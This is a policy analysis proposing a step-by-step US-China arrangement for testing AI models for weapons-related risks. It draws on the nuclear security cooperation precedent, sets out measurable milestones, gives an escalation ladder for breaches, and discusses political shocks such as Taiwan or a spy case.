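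The two countries' weapons laboratories began cooperating on guarding and accounting for nuclear material in the mid-1990s, and demonstrated equipment together in Beijing in 1998. The exchanges stopped the following year, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, lost his job amid suspicions that he had spied for China. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58.

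Cooperation returned in a more modest form. In 2011, the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training center in Beijing, which opened in 2016. It teaches people to protect civilian nuclear sites, and teaching this reveals much less than sharing weapon designs would.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why countries succeed or fail in passing safety methods to rivals. He argues that political will is not enough when a safety technology is complex, because much of the knowledge passes only through sustained contact between the two sides' scientists. Testing AI models also depends on this kind of knowledge. A written procedure won't teach someone which of a model's answers would be useful to an attacker, and experienced testers learn this partly by arguing over cases.

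The two governments can freely share the fact that a filter can run separately from the model, and how to measure how often it blocks harmless questions. This is the AI counterpart of sharing the general idea of a lock. They should keep the filter's exact triggers and their secret questions to themselves, because those are more comparable to the warhead than to the lock. A joint training course for testers, using only harmless questions, would be the closest equivalent to the Beijing center.

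The precedent's timetable is discouraging. Twelve years passed between the end of the laboratory exchanges and the agreement on the center, and construction and preparation took five more. Nuclear security methods change slowly enough to remain useful after such a gap, but a twelve-year-old method for testing AI would be useless. The AI work also depends on private companies, whereas the weapons laboratories belonged to governments that could order them to take part.

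### Five steps and how to tell when each is finished

A sequence is useful only if both governments can tell when to move on. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Step | Who does the work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | CAISI and the NNSA, with Shanghai AI Laboratory and other CnAISDA members | Reviewers from each country separately sort 300 practice requests and agree on at least 285 |
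| Parallel tests of one public model | CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Their refusal rates on 300 shared questions differ by at most five percentage points |
| Matching thresholds | Congress and the Commerce Department; the Cyberspace Administration and its standards committee | The two national tests pass and fail the same models out of ten |
| Notice of releases | The Treasury and He's office | For six months, a notice has preceded every release that the rule covers |
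| Inspection | CAISI and a Chinese body yet to be chosen | Each side has tested one unreleased model from the other country and recorded a pass or a fail |

For the first step, about half of the 300 practice requests should be ones a model ought to refuse. If 270 were plainly harmless, a reviewer who allowed everything would agree with a careful colleague 90 percent of the time without recognising any dangerous requests.

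The second step should use a model that neither government feels obliged to defend, such as an older one from the French company Mistral. If the model refuses about 90 percent of the shared questions, chance alone will rarely put the two laboratories' results more than five percentage points apart. A larger gap would suggest that the laboratories are running the model or judging its answers differently. Finding the cause would be a good first task for the technical group.

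If two tests give the same verdicts on ten models, that is reasonable evidence that their thresholds agree. Tests that gave the same verdict only 80 percent of the time would match on all ten with a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. The ten should include several models close to the pass mark, because a model that refuses nothing would fail both tests even if their thresholds differed.

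This third step is the hardest for Washington, because a binding threshold needs a law, while CAISI can carry out the first two steps under its existing role. The fourth step, advance notice of releases, has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration learns about new public chatbots through its filing system, but the American government gets early access only to some models, and only if their developers agree. A notice would give the model's name, release date, test result and digital fingerprint, and say whether the weights will be public. Companies keep launch dates secret, so a week's notice is more realistic than a month's. Each side could easily check the other's notices against the releases it sees.

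#### Other proposed agendas

The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks:

- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries will publish their research on aligning and controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The US and Chinese governments have agreed in principle to the first and set a date for more talks, but they have not published a definition or made a declaration on research. Its list is about slowing AI development if people risk losing control of AI, so it has no equivalent of a test or a pass mark.

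The Center for American Progress argues for publishing research even if China does not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might build the results into open-weight models that Americans use. This is a good argument, but it is weaker for safeguards against weapons requests, since describing in detail how a filter recognises such requests would also help people evade it.

AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer proposed two topics in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as a shared understanding of risk and best practices for reducing it. These topics correspond closely to the first two steps. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some trust.

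The Chinese side seems willing to start in the same place. Yuyuan Tantian, citing people involved in the negotiations, wrote that the November round would take up specific issues. It listed common categories and grades of risk first, then rules for reporting incidents, including what should happen to a side that fails to report. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) would then turn to what developers must do before they release a system, which is the subject of the third step. Asia Society expects the whole process to last at least one to two years.

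### Responding to a breach

A developer's breach is different from a government's. If a Chinese model fails and the Cyberspace Administration makes the company fix it, the arrangement has worked. The serious case is a government that hides a failure or refuses to act on it. The responses could escalate as follows:

1. **Query.** The side that found the failure sends the score and the model's fingerprint, without the questions. The other side replies within five days.
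2. **Second test.** A different team repeats the test within two weeks.
3. **Correction.** The developer's own government has 30 days to get the model fixed or taken offline.
4. **Restriction of one model.** If nothing happens, the other country stops its companies from hosting or selling that model.
5. **Suspension of one part.** If the government itself is at fault, the other side suspends a specific benefit, such as recognition of its test certificates, and sets a date to review the decision.
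6. **Suspension of the arrangement.** This is for repeated concealment. The incident channel stays open.

A developer can't correct the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it should instead have to keep its next model's weights private for longer while testers examine them.

A government that wants to protest would do better to stop recognizing the other country's certificates than to suspend inspections. The other country's developers would lose sales, but the testing would continue. Suspending inspections would be a mistake because the side that does so can no longer see what the other is doing. Governments will still be tempted to do it first, because it is the most visible way to protest.

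### Shocks that could stop the work

#### A change of American policy

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in 2025. The present channel depends heavily on Bessent, He and the two presidents, and Trump has about two years left in office. Congress could also change US policy before then. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. A ban would leave little room for the present talks, but a Congress that wanted to regulate AI might also pass the federal weapons rule that the third step requires.

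The nearest deadline is 10 January 2027, when the trade truce expires unless the two governments extend it again. China has also threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. As long as the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a breakdown in those talks could stop the dialogue too. The governments could reduce that risk by giving the technical group its own written mandate, as they did with agriculture, and including a commitment that the group will keep meeting if the trade talks stop.

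#### Taiwan

China cut off military dialogues over Taiwan in 2022 and could do the same to this one. At Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to avoid major disruptions over the island, and Trump said he does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His remark eases tensions for now. In a real crisis, no clause would keep ministers talking, and the two sides could hope at most that national rules stay in force and the duty officers keep answering.

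#### A spy case

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the China AI Safety and Development Association could begin by comparing how they test whether models help people make weapons. The two governments could then use those tests to negotiate shared limits on such help.

The case of 1999 is the better guide to what would happen if the testers themselves came under suspicion. Even if both presidents decide to ignore a scandal, a scientist whose colleague is under investigation will stop answering emails from the other country. The first two steps should therefore use only public models and material that both governments have cleared for exchange, with a record of everything exchanged. If investigators later accuse a tester of passing secrets, that record may be the best defense for both the tester and the program.
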